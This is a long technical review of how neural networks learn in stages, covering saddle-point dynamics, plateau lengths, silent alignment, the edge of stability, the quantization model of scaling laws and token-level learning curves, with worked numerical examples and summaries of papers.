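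A stage of training begins near a saddle with effective width h. A tiny deviation grows and breaks one of the relationships between units, which brings the network close to a manifold with effective width h + 1. The loss falls quickly as the network moves along this manifold towards a critical point, which is a solution for a network with h + 1 units. If h + 1 units are too few for the task, this solution is typically another saddle of the full network, and the process repeats. In six small examples with different architectures, training paused at a solution that one unit could compute, then ended at one that required two.

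This account gives "simple" a definite meaning, namely how few units of a given architecture can express the solution:

- In a linear network, a simpler solution has lower rank, which means that it uses fewer independent input-output patterns.
- In a ReLU network, it has fewer kinks, the places where the slope of the function changes.
- In a convolutional network, it requires fewer kernels.
- In an attention network, it requires fewer heads.

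Simplicity in this sense is relative to the architecture. A function that one attention head can express might need many ReLU neurons.

### Stages from the data and stages from the starting weights

Critical points and manifolds exist whether or not training goes near them. Zhang and colleagues analyze two-layer networks that start with very small weights and find two separate reasons why training does go near them.

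In linear networks, learning pauses near saddle points because the data's modes have different singular values. While the weights are small, the component of each unit's weights along a mode with singular value σ grows like e^(σt), where t is training time. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and the weights start at about 0.001, the weights along the weak mode have reached only about 0.01 when those along the strong mode reach 1. All the units then point in nearly the same direction, so the network behaves as if it had one unit.

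When a unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, the random starting weights cause one unit to grow while the others stay close to zero, even if nothing in the data favors that unit. This happens in linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax step that turns scores into attention weights. The growth resembles dv/dt = v², where a small head start becomes a large lead. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, by t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.08.

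The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units to a linear network hardly changes its loss curve, because all the units grow together. Adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together. Making all the singular values equal leaves a linear network with only its initial plateau, after which it learns all the modes in a single drop in loss. Linear attention trained on data balanced in the same way keeps its later plateaus, but they become shorter.

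Two loss curves can therefore show similar steps for different reasons. Steps that come from the data should appear with every seed. When the starting weights cause the steps, the seed determines which unit grows first and affects how long each plateau lasts, so a single run is weak evidence about the task.

### How long the first plateau lasts

In the worked example, the initial wait grows with the logarithm of 1/s₀. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) shows that this logarithmic growth is one of three possibilities. The paper covers networks of any depth in which the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size.

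A chain of single weights gives the idea. If r weights all equal w, and the rest multiply the signal by a constant κ, then while w is small

dw/dt ≈ κΓw^(r−1)

Here Γ measures how strongly the input correlates with the target. Each weight's gradient contains the product of the other small weights, which gives the exponent r − 1. With one small layer, the speed does not depend on w, so the wait is roughly constant. With two, w grows exponentially and the wait is proportional to ln(1/ε), as in the worked example. With three or more, the wait is proportional to 1/ε^(r−2). The times for w to reach 0.1 when κΓ = 1 are as follows.

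| Small layers | Starting from 0.001 | Starting from 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |

The paper's main result is that the same three laws hold for nonlinear networks with smooth activations such as tanh. In linear networks, gradient flow exactly preserves the difference in size between neighbouring layers (in the two-weight example, a² − b² never changes). Nonlinear networks preserve it only approximately, but Rawal and DeWeese prove that the error near the saddle is small enough for the small layers to keep growing together. Total depth and width affect only the constant factor.

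For a network with a single output y, Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average over the training data of the target multiplied by the input. Rawal and DeWeese tested the laws on images of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each number of small layers, they set the unknown constant from one measurement. The predictions for other starting sizes and for the second dataset closely matched the observed times. The agreement also held with ordinary gradient descent and with small random batches.

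The theory does not apply if Γ is zero. For example, if the target is the product of two independent inputs, each with mean zero, neither input alone correlates with the target, so Γ is zero. Any escape from the saddle must then come from higher-order terms and follow a different timescale.

### One drop can contain several features

Rawal and DeWeese show why a network may not learn exactly one feature at each drop in a staircase-shaped loss curve. They used a target that is a sum of several nonlinear features, each depending on its own direction in the input, and asked whether the network learns them one at a time as it leaves the first saddle.

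Near the saddle the network is almost linear, so only the correlation between the target and the inputs drives learning. With a single output, this correlation is one vector, however many features contribute to it. The network's weights grow along that vector, so its overlaps with all the features rise together in fixed proportions. If the features are perpendicular and the inputs are whitened, these proportions match the features' relative strengths in the target.

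Two equally strong features can also largely cancel each other if their contributions point in nearly opposite directions. Γ is then small and the plateau is long, even though each feature would be easy to learn alone. Across 18 test conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by an average of 0.8%. Measures that combined the features' strengths but ignored their directions were off by 38% to 49%.

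This result is consistent with the behavior of the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues because those networks had many outputs. Their correlations form a matrix with several singular values, so different modes can leave the saddle point at different times. Rawal and DeWeese cover only the first escape, and they note that the network might still learn the nonlinear parts of the features one by one afterwards.

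A drop in the loss need not correspond to a particular neuron either. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, trained wide two-layer networks to imitate a target network of the same shape. In the first two stages of improvement, the learner's neurons collectively learned the linear and quadratic parts of the target, and no single one closely resembled a neuron in the target. Many of the neurons specialized only in a third stage, each lining up with a particular target neuron. A researcher who looked for individual features at a checkpoint just before the third stage would find almost none, even though the loss had already fallen twice.

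Zhou and colleagues contrast this with the narrow networks that Saad and Solla analyzed in the 1990s. Those networks plateau because every neuron in the learner resembles every target neuron equally. The plateau ends when small differences between the learner's neurons grow large enough to break this symmetry.

### Change while the loss is flat

During the middle plateau, s₂ grows while the loss hardly changes. A neuron can also turn towards a stronger mode with little change in the loss. Suppose a neuron in a linear network has tiny incoming weights that start out pointing equally towards a mode with singular value 3 and a mode with singular value 1. The two components grow like e^(3t) and e^t, so their ratio is e^(2t). By t = 1.5 this ratio is about 20, and the neuron points within 3 degrees of the stronger mode. In the worked example, the loss has fallen by only half a percent by then.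 Smaller starting weights delay the drop in the loss without delaying the turn.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They described it using the tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of inputs, how much a gradient step on one changes the network's output on the other. In silent alignment, the kernel acquires its final pattern while the weights are small and before the loss falls appreciably, and then only grows in overall size. They observed the effect in networks with small starting weights and whitened data, and found that it can weaken when the data is not whitened.

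Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, calculated the two phases for large networks with random starting weights. They let the number of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow together, and they set the starting scale with a small number ρ. The directions that the network uses line up with those in the data within a time that does not depend on ρ, during which the loss stays at its initial value. The loss starts to fall only later, on a timescale proportional to ln(1/ρ). By time t the network has learned the singular values above roughly

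ln(1/ρ) / (2t)

as long as it has enough hidden neurons for them. This is the formula from the two-weight example turned around. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, the network learns a singular value of 2 at about t = 4.6 and a singular value of 1 at about t = 9.2. Simulations with 500 inputs approached the predicted curves as ρ became smaller. In the limit of very large networks, there are so many closely spaced singular values that the separate steps merge into a continuous decline.

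Similar changes occur at later plateaus and in nonlinear networks. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They considered saddles where some neurons are active and the others have weights near zero. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle on a direction.

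In a checkpoint from the middle of a plateau, the directions of the small weights or the pattern of the tangent kernel may therefore reveal what the network is about to learn. Ablation would probably miss it, because the small weights contribute almost nothing to the output and removing them barely changes it. The exact results still rely on idealized data and very small starting weights.

### When the stages disappear

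Small starting weights are the most important condition in most of this theory. If both products in the two-mode example start at 0.1, they reach half their targets at t = 0.56 and t = 1.10, so the drops overlap and the loss curve has no plateau.

If a network's output is scaled up enough, tiny changes to its weights are sufficient to fit the data, and the output is then nearly a linear function of the parameters. Theorists call this the lazy regime. With squared error, the loss surface of a linear model is a bowl without saddles, and the error shrinks smoothly as a sum of exponentials. Simon and colleagues illustrate this regime with a network of 200 ReLU neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier, the neurons grow and gather around the three target directions, but with a multiplier 300 times larger they hardly move, although the loss still drops. They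 also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to the lazy regime, in which case saddle-to-saddle theory would explain little about it.

Most networks probably lie between the extremes. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus shorten gradually as the starting weights grow, but at intermediate scales the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A network with a smooth loss curve may therefore still have learned in order. Stages can also occur without small starting weights. For example, a linear network that starts with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation has a fast initial drop in loss, followed by plateaus. The condition that matters in their theory is starting near a manifold with too few effective units for the task, and very small weights are one way to satisfy it.

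The route away from each saddle must also follow such a manifold, and this condition fails for some common networks. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights begins like a linear one, with all its neurons' weights proportional to each other. But the weights do not stay proportional once tanh is no longer nearly linear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, although Saxe and colleagues simulated one that learned in similar steps.

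Gradient flow leaves out the noise from random batches. This noise can push parameters off a saddle, but Fujiwara and two coauthors (2020) found the opposite effect in a small network of the kind that Fukumizu and Amari studied. There, noise drew the parameters towards settings where neurons duplicate one another, and learning was much slower than with noiseless gradient descent. Rawal and DeWeese's tests with random batches support the gradient-flow account only for the first plateau in their setting.

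The largest gap in the theory concerns deeper networks. The embedded critical points and invariant manifolds that Zhang and colleagues describe exist in deep networks, including ones with attention layers, but their analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deeper networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture. Kumar and Haupt also saw training leave one saddle and approach another in experiments, but they describe a proof for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. It is also unclear which layers of a transformer would recruit new units at each stage, or whether the network might recruit entire layers instead.

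Zhang and colleagues also do not know whether their list of critical points is complete. If it were, every plateau near a critical point would mean that the network was computing something a narrower network could compute. But particular datasets might create other critical points, and a loss can also flatten far from any critical point. Researchers therefore need to take measurements on the network itself to determine what a given plateau means.

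## Measurements: whether real networks pass near saddle points

In 2014, most researchers blamed the difficulty of training neural networks on bad local minima. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points were the bigger problem, because loss surfaces have so many dimensions. If a critical point were equally likely to curve up or down in each of 100 directions, independently, only about one in 10³⁰ would curve up in all of them and so be a minimum. Real curvatures are not independent, but physicists had derived a similar result for random smooth functions of many variables. In those functions, a critical point with a high error almost always has some directions that curve down, and the share of such directions grows with the error. Nearly all the minima have an error close to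 the lowest possible.

A network's loss is not a random function, so the team looked for critical points in small networks trained on images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They used Newton's method, which jumps to the point where the gradient would be zero if it changed linearly. This method can converge to saddles as well as minima. For handwritten digits, they started 100 searches near points on 20 training runs and another 100 at random parameter settings. The critical points they found lay along a curve, with the share of negative eigenvalues rising with the loss, much as in the random functions.

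Even if this result is correct, it is evidence more about the loss surface than about training. A search that starts on a training path can end far from it, so training may never have come near the saddle point the search finds.

Their other evidence does concern training. They designed a variant of Newton's method called saddle-free Newton, which divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. This speeds up movement in weakly curved directions and pushes the parameters away from saddles. When ordinary training of an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) stalled at a squared error of 1.0, switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57. A nearby saddle would explain the improvement, but so would a long valley with a gently sloping floor. A recurrent network gave slightly better evidence, because saddle-free Newton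 ended a stall there while a Newton variant that ignores negative curvature had little success.

### Straight lines through the loss surface

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a network's starting parameters θ₀ and its trained parameters θ₁, and computed the loss at points along the line between them:

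θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α running from 0 to 1

They did this for seven models, including convolutional and recurrent networks. In most of them the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but training had gone around it.

Training does not follow the straight line, so Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the loss between the line and the path that training took. One network's path ran through a narrow canyon. But the paths seemed to leave the saddle near the origin easily, and they found no evidence that a saddle or a local minimum had slowed training. They suspected more ordinary causes of slow training, such as noisy gradients and curvatures that differ greatly between directions.

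The straight-line test can miss a saddle. The two-mode linear network, with targets of 3 and 1, stalls near a second saddle at a loss of 0.5. Along the straight line from its start to its solution, the two products are about 3α² and α², so the loss is 5(1 − α²)². This falls from 5 to 0 without showing the plateau at 0.5, because the line bypasses the second saddle. The plots of the actual path are stronger evidence, but they show the loss against position, not time, so a slow stretch is easy to overlook. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that they had studied only networks that train well, and had plotted the loss over the whole training set, whereas each training step uses only a batch.

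Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test on larger image classifiers, this time measuring the loss on test images. The smooth slope reappeared for handwritten digits. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection, it did not drop until the very end.

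Lines that began slightly later in training, from about step 16 of 62,560, crossed a barrier on the way to the finished CIFAR-10 networks, meaning that the loss rose before it fell. The barrier disappeared only when the line began after 2,000 steps for one network and 8,000 for the other. The simple picture from 2014 was therefore partly a result of using easy tasks. The barriers do not show that training was difficult, because training did not follow these lines.

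### Searches that stop in the wrong place

Frye and colleagues re-examined the search for critical points and found that it often stops at gradient-flat points instead. This happens because practical versions of Newton's method accept a step only if it makes the gradient smaller, so they can get stuck at a local minimum of the gradient's size that isn't a critical point.

Along one axis of their two-parameter example, the slope is x³ − 6x + 9. It equals 5 at x = 2, falls to 3.3 at x = 1.41 and rises to 4 at x = 1. A search that starts at x = 2 and takes small steps to reduce the slope stops at x = 1.41, because moving either way makes the slope steeper. The only true critical point is at x = −3, and the slope climbs to 14.7 on the way there.

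The same thing can happen in a network with many directions of zero curvature. A small step p changes the gradient by approximately Hp, where H is the Hessian. If the gradient lies entirely in directions of zero curvature, Hp is at right angles to it for every p, so no small step can cancel any of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't have this problem because it just continues down the slope.

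As a control, the team ran searches on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. The method found them as long as the team kept only results with an extremely small gradient. With a looser cutoff, the results showed the wrong relationship between loss and negative curvature.

They then studied a nonlinear autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended at approximate critical points, 28 in gradient-flat regions, and the rest at neither. In 89 of the searches, the gradient at some point lay almost entirely in directions of near-zero curvature. One search stopped where the squared length of the gradient was 0.00002, which is smaller than any value the team saw while training the network but about 2,000 times too large to count as a critical point by their standard.

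Frye and colleagues plotted loss against the share of negative eigenvalues for the flattest points in their searches and got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. However, most of these points were not critical points. The few that were had a different pattern, with a small share of negative eigenvalues and the same loss as a network that outputs the average image whatever its input. These points resemble the saddle where a network has learned almost nothing, which according to the theory occurs at the start of training.

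The 2014 curve is therefore poor evidence about critical points. Dauphin and colleagues gave no cutoff for the size of the gradient, so readers can't tell what their searches found. Their claim about saddles could still be true. However, Frye and colleagues found a bad local minimum in a third network, which had more parameters than training examples and was trained to memorise random labels for 50 digits. The loss there was 0.69, no better than guessing between the two labels. All these networks are tiny, and the experiments tested the search method, not whether gradient descent slows down near saddles.

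In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) followed the training of small networks for much longer than usual and found that many runs that seemed to have reached a flat minimum were still moving. In these runs, two neurons' incoming weights were becoming identical while their outgoing weights grew without limit in opposite directions, and the loss kept falling extremely slowly. These channels run parallel to the lines of saddles that Fukumizu and Amari discovered. In networks without bias terms (adjustable constants added to each neuron's input), 10% to 30% of runs ended on stable stretches of the lines themselves, but adding bias terms removed nearly all of those stretches.

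### Step-like learning in vision networks

The evidence that best fits saddle-to-saddle dynamics in larger networks is that some of them learn in steps. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn from images without labels. Such a network turns each image into a vector, and training pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image. The team solved a simplified, infinitely wide version of one method, starting from small weights, and found that the vectors come to use one new dimension at a time, in separate steps. They then saw the same pattern in deep convolutional networks trained with three methods of this kind.

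Rawal and DeWeese cite similar step-like loss curves that Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2025 for convolutional networks trained with labels and for vision transformers, which are transformers applied to images. The curves depend on the scale of the starting weights, or on a setting that controls how much the network's internal features change. The theory predicts this dependence, and being able to vary the steps by changing a setting is stronger evidence than a single suggestive curve. But steps that appear at specially chosen settings are weak evidence of how often ordinary training passes near saddles.

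Neither steps in the loss nor negative Hessian eigenvalues are enough to show that a network passes near a saddle. A network with three or more layers and small initial weights starts near the origin, which is a saddle with no negative eigenvalues because both the gradient and the Hessian vanish there, as they do for L = ½(1 − abc)² at a = b = c = 0. The Hessian also usually has some negative eigenvalues during training even when no saddle is near. A convincing test would show that the gradient stays small throughout the plateau, identify the direction in which the parameters escape, and check that smaller initial weights lengthen the plateau by the predicted amount.

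### The edge of stability

The theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics mostly assumes gradient flow, with infinitely small steps. Real steps are finite, and this matters most in the directions where the loss curves upward most steeply. For L = ½Sx², whose curvature is S, one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

If S is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and moves farther from 0 at every step. With S = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and x shrinks from 1 to about 0.11 in ten steps. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x grows from 1 to about 6.2 in ten steps.

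For a network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian takes the place of S, and researchers call it the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones.

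In one run with η = 0.01, the sharpness crossed 200 and the parameters began to oscillate. The loss spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed falling. In another run, the sharpness began rising again as soon as the learning rate was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300. The curvature at a checkpoint therefore partly reflects the learning rate at the time.

Smaller steps can avoid the edge of stability, but they often make training unreasonably slow. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228, so staying below the edge would require a learning rate below 0.0009. Sharpness rises less in networks that are wider, shallower or trained on easier tasks.

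### Why training survives, and the averaged path

The two-parameter loss L = ½yx² shows why the oscillation does not grow without limit. The curvature along x is y. The derivative with respect to y is ½x², which is positive on both sides of x = 0, so every swing lowers y. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 21, the swings grow to about 1.5 and the loss rises from 0.1 to 22. By then y has fallen below 20, so the swings shrink, and y settles near 18.9. In a real network, the ordinary gradient tends to push the sharpness back up, and the cycle repeats.

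Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into an equation for the path with the oscillations averaged out. When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the averaged parameters follow

dθ/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

Here t counts steps, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The pushes to either side cancel in the average, but their effect on the sharpness does not. To find σ², the team reasoned that it must be just large enough to hold S at 2/η, which gives

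σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote the dot product. Substituting this value removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The loss never rises along this central flow, but it falls more slowly than under gradient flow from the same point.

In a small vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 3,600. A more general version of the equation covers several eigenvalues at once. The central flow stayed close to the real parameters throughout, while gradient flow drifted away after the sharpness first reached 200.

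Theories based on gradient flow are therefore most reliable before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The two-mode example never reaches that threshold at ordinary learning rates, since its largest eigenvalue is at most 6. Small starting weights usually mean low curvature, so the first plateau of a real run probably also comes before the threshold, but later plateaus may not. If a saddle that gradient flow would visit lies in a region too sharp for the chosen learning rate, training is likely to take another route.

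The equation also allows the averaged path to stop where the gradient is not zero, which cannot happen under gradient flow. This occurs when the direction that lowers the loss is exactly the direction that raises the sharpness. A plateau at the edge of stability may therefore have no critical point nearby. Conversely, a checkpoint can have a large gradient even when the averaged path is close to a saddle, because most of the gradient at a given step goes into the oscillation. Averaging the parameters over neighbouring steps before measuring the gradient would reduce this problem.

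The derivation is heuristic, and the central flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates. Errors are also more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. Cohen, Damian and colleagues extended the method to RMSProp, which is Adam without one of its running averages, but only for full-batch training. They leave finding an equivalent of the central flow for random batches as an open problem. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, though larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

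## What a loss curve shows and what it hides

Measuring sharpness or searching for saddles requires the network's parameters, but for many training runs the only public record is a loss curve. For a large language model, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, usually without visible steps. It often follows a power law, meaning that the part of the loss above some floor shrinks by the same factor each time the amount of training data doubles. Such a smooth curve could come from gradual learning or from many sudden improvements at different times.

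### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out how this could happen. They assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Number the skills from the most to the least often needed, and suppose that a random example requires skill k with probability

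p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose also that each example requires only one skill, and that learning it lowers the loss on those examples by the same amount for every skill. A network that has the first n skills still does badly on examples that require the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^−α

The exponent changes from −(1+α) to −α because summing the tail of a power law works like integrating it. Finally, suppose that the network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples that require it. The number of training examples D needed to reach skill n is then proportional to 1/p_n, which is proportional to n^(1+α). So n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and

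remaining loss ∝ D^−α/(1+α)

For example, let α = 0.4 and let each skill take 1,000 relevant examples to learn.

| Skill | Share of examples that require it | Training examples before the network learns it | Loss remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3,100 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 78,000 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2.0 million | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 49 million | 5% |

Between the last two rows, the network learns 900 skills, each in a single jump. Each jump removes at most about 0.05% of the original loss, so the plotted curve looks smooth.

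### Which assumptions matter

The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the skill frequencies, so the model largely replaces the question of why the loss follows a power law with the question of why the skill frequencies do. The assumption of equal gains matters less, because Michaud and colleagues tried other choices and still got power laws, exactly or with a small logarithmic correction.

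They tested the model on an artificial dataset with 500 tasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects a task. Each task is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The task frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

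However, the loss fell faster with training steps S than the theory predicts, roughly as S^−0.45 instead of S^−0.29. One reason is that the time to learn a task of frequency p was proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so the network learned rare tasks sooner than expected. Using p^−0.81 in the derivation changes the prediction only to S^−0.35. Some of the remaining gap may arise because there were only 500 tasks, whereas the formula assumes infinitely many.

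*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, although it predicts the effect of parameter count more accurately. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for both, which seems closer to published scaling results.

Another objection, made in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), is that the quantisation model treats skills as separate contributions when some are built from others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds prerequisites to the model by making the time to learn a skill proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency. If the number of relevant examples required grows with rank k as k^δ, the exponent becomes α/(1+α+δ). With α = 0.4 and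 δ = 0.2, it would be 0.25 instead of 0.29.

Prerequisites can also produce a staircase within one task. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks whose answer is 0 only if two hidden bits are both 1. One bit was private to the task and the other was shared with other tasks. A network that can compute only the private bit can determine the answer when that bit is 0, but can do no better than chance when it is 1. Its loss is zero in the first case and one bit in the second, for an average of half a bit. The loss on one such task plateaued near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned to compute the shared bit.

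Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, derived a similar result from gradient descent, without assuming discrete skills. They analysed a two-layer network that learns to imitate a target network with many neurons of unequal strength. The network learns each target neuron abruptly, but the total loss follows a smooth power law. The proof requires idealized random inputs and target neurons that point in perpendicular directions.

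Researchers have also begun to use the model for practical questions. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to training that repeats the same text many times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so D must count only unique data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to study why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation might also learn more from each token.

Whether language consists of discrete skills is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This could be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp curve as one skill and a gradual curve as many. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be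 the simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because each size had only one run.

They also tried to count skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similar the model's gradients on them were. The group sizes fell with rank as a power of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. But the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial tasks, where the true power was −1.4, so its results are only weak evidence for the theory.

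### Following single tokens through a run

A more direct approach is to record the loss on individual tokens throughout training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for one million tokens of unseen text in five training runs. For each token in its context, they measured:

- the final surprisal (another name for the loss on a single token)
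- when the model learned it
- how much the curve varied within a run and between runs
- how much the model later forgot

The loss on individual tokens often had sudden rises as well as falls, and these were surprisingly consistent from run to run. Random noise would not recur this way. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. Chang and colleagues say that, overall, the models learned short word sequences early and then gradually refined the rarer ones.

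Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tried to rebuild the whole loss curve from single tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and fitted each validation token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t−τ)))]

Here Δ is the size of the drop, λ its sharpness and τ the time of its midpoint. They then gave every token the same average drop, kept only the individual times τ, and could still reproduce the rate at which the total loss fell. In a check on a model with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in that rate, depending on the data and the tokenizer. The loss dropped early for tokens from books and web pages and late for code. It also dropped earlier for tokens that the model could predict from a short context than for those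 that required a long one.

The match is weaker evidence for sudden learning than it appears, because the fitted formula allows each token only one drop. If a token's loss falls in three small steps, the formula fits one wide drop, and the average can still be correct. The agreement between seeds is better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that the same token's loss dropped at about the same time in three runs, and they take this as a sign that the text, not the optimizer, determines the timing. Comparing seeds helps rule out random noise, but it cannot rule out the learning-rate schedule, which would affect every run at the same step if the runs share it. This model's constant learning rate after the warm-up is a better reason to discount the schedule.

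### Splitting the loss by direction

Predicting even one token can require more than one skill. In 367 + 255 = 622, the tens digit of the answer requires adding 6 and 5 and also carrying a 1 from the units. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to separate such skills by splitting each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. Their method, POLCA, has four steps.

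1. Build a set of directions. At regular intervals during training, compute the Hessian of the loss, remove the directions already collected, and add the eigenvector with the largest remaining eigenvalue. The directions are all perpendicular to one another.
2. Divide up each example's change in loss. Between checkpoints θ_t and θ_(t+1), the share of example x that belongs to direction b is approximately ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩, plus a small correction for curvature. If the loss on x has a slope of −2 along b and the parameters move 0.01 along b, the share is −0.02. Adding up the shares over time gives a curve for x along b.
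3. For each direction separately, cluster the examples whose curves have similar shapes. The same token can belong to different clusters for different directions.
4. Find where each curve accelerates most. If F(t) is how far the loss has fallen by step t, this is the step that maximises [F(t+Δ) − F(t)] − [F(t) − F(t−Δ)] for a chosen interval Δ.

In the paper, the last formula uses the loss itself in place of F. Taken literally, that formula would give the end of a drop instead of its start, so some of the reported times may be slightly late. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough "hidden" if it comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

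At the edge of stability, training oscillates along the directions with the largest curvature, so the team discards any direction along which the average loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, it also removes the tokens whose own loss rises along it, nearly half of the tokens in the arithmetic experiment.

That experiment used a transformer with three layers and about 9 million parameters, trained to add three-digit numbers. The team collected 50 directions and followed 5,000 answer digits. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly grouped digits by their position in the answer, because the model learned different positions at different times, but it did not group them by whether they involved a carry. The table compares methods by the highest share of carries in any cluster and by the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000.

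| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Part of POLCA's advantage in the first column comes from having more attempts. The ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, whereas POLCA gives one for each direction, and the table lists the best. Random directions also allowed multiple attempts and reached 90%, so for finding carries, splitting the loss seems to matter more than choosing the directions carefully. The choice matters much more for hidden breakthroughs. The team also tuned the clustering on this same task, so the arithmetic result shows that the method can work but doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar problem.

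For English, they trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the other 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A cluster got such a label if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of it, either at the token itself or at one of the three positions before it. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. In another case, the curves for two clusters moved in opposite directions. One cluster held noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other held similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Some clusters' curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

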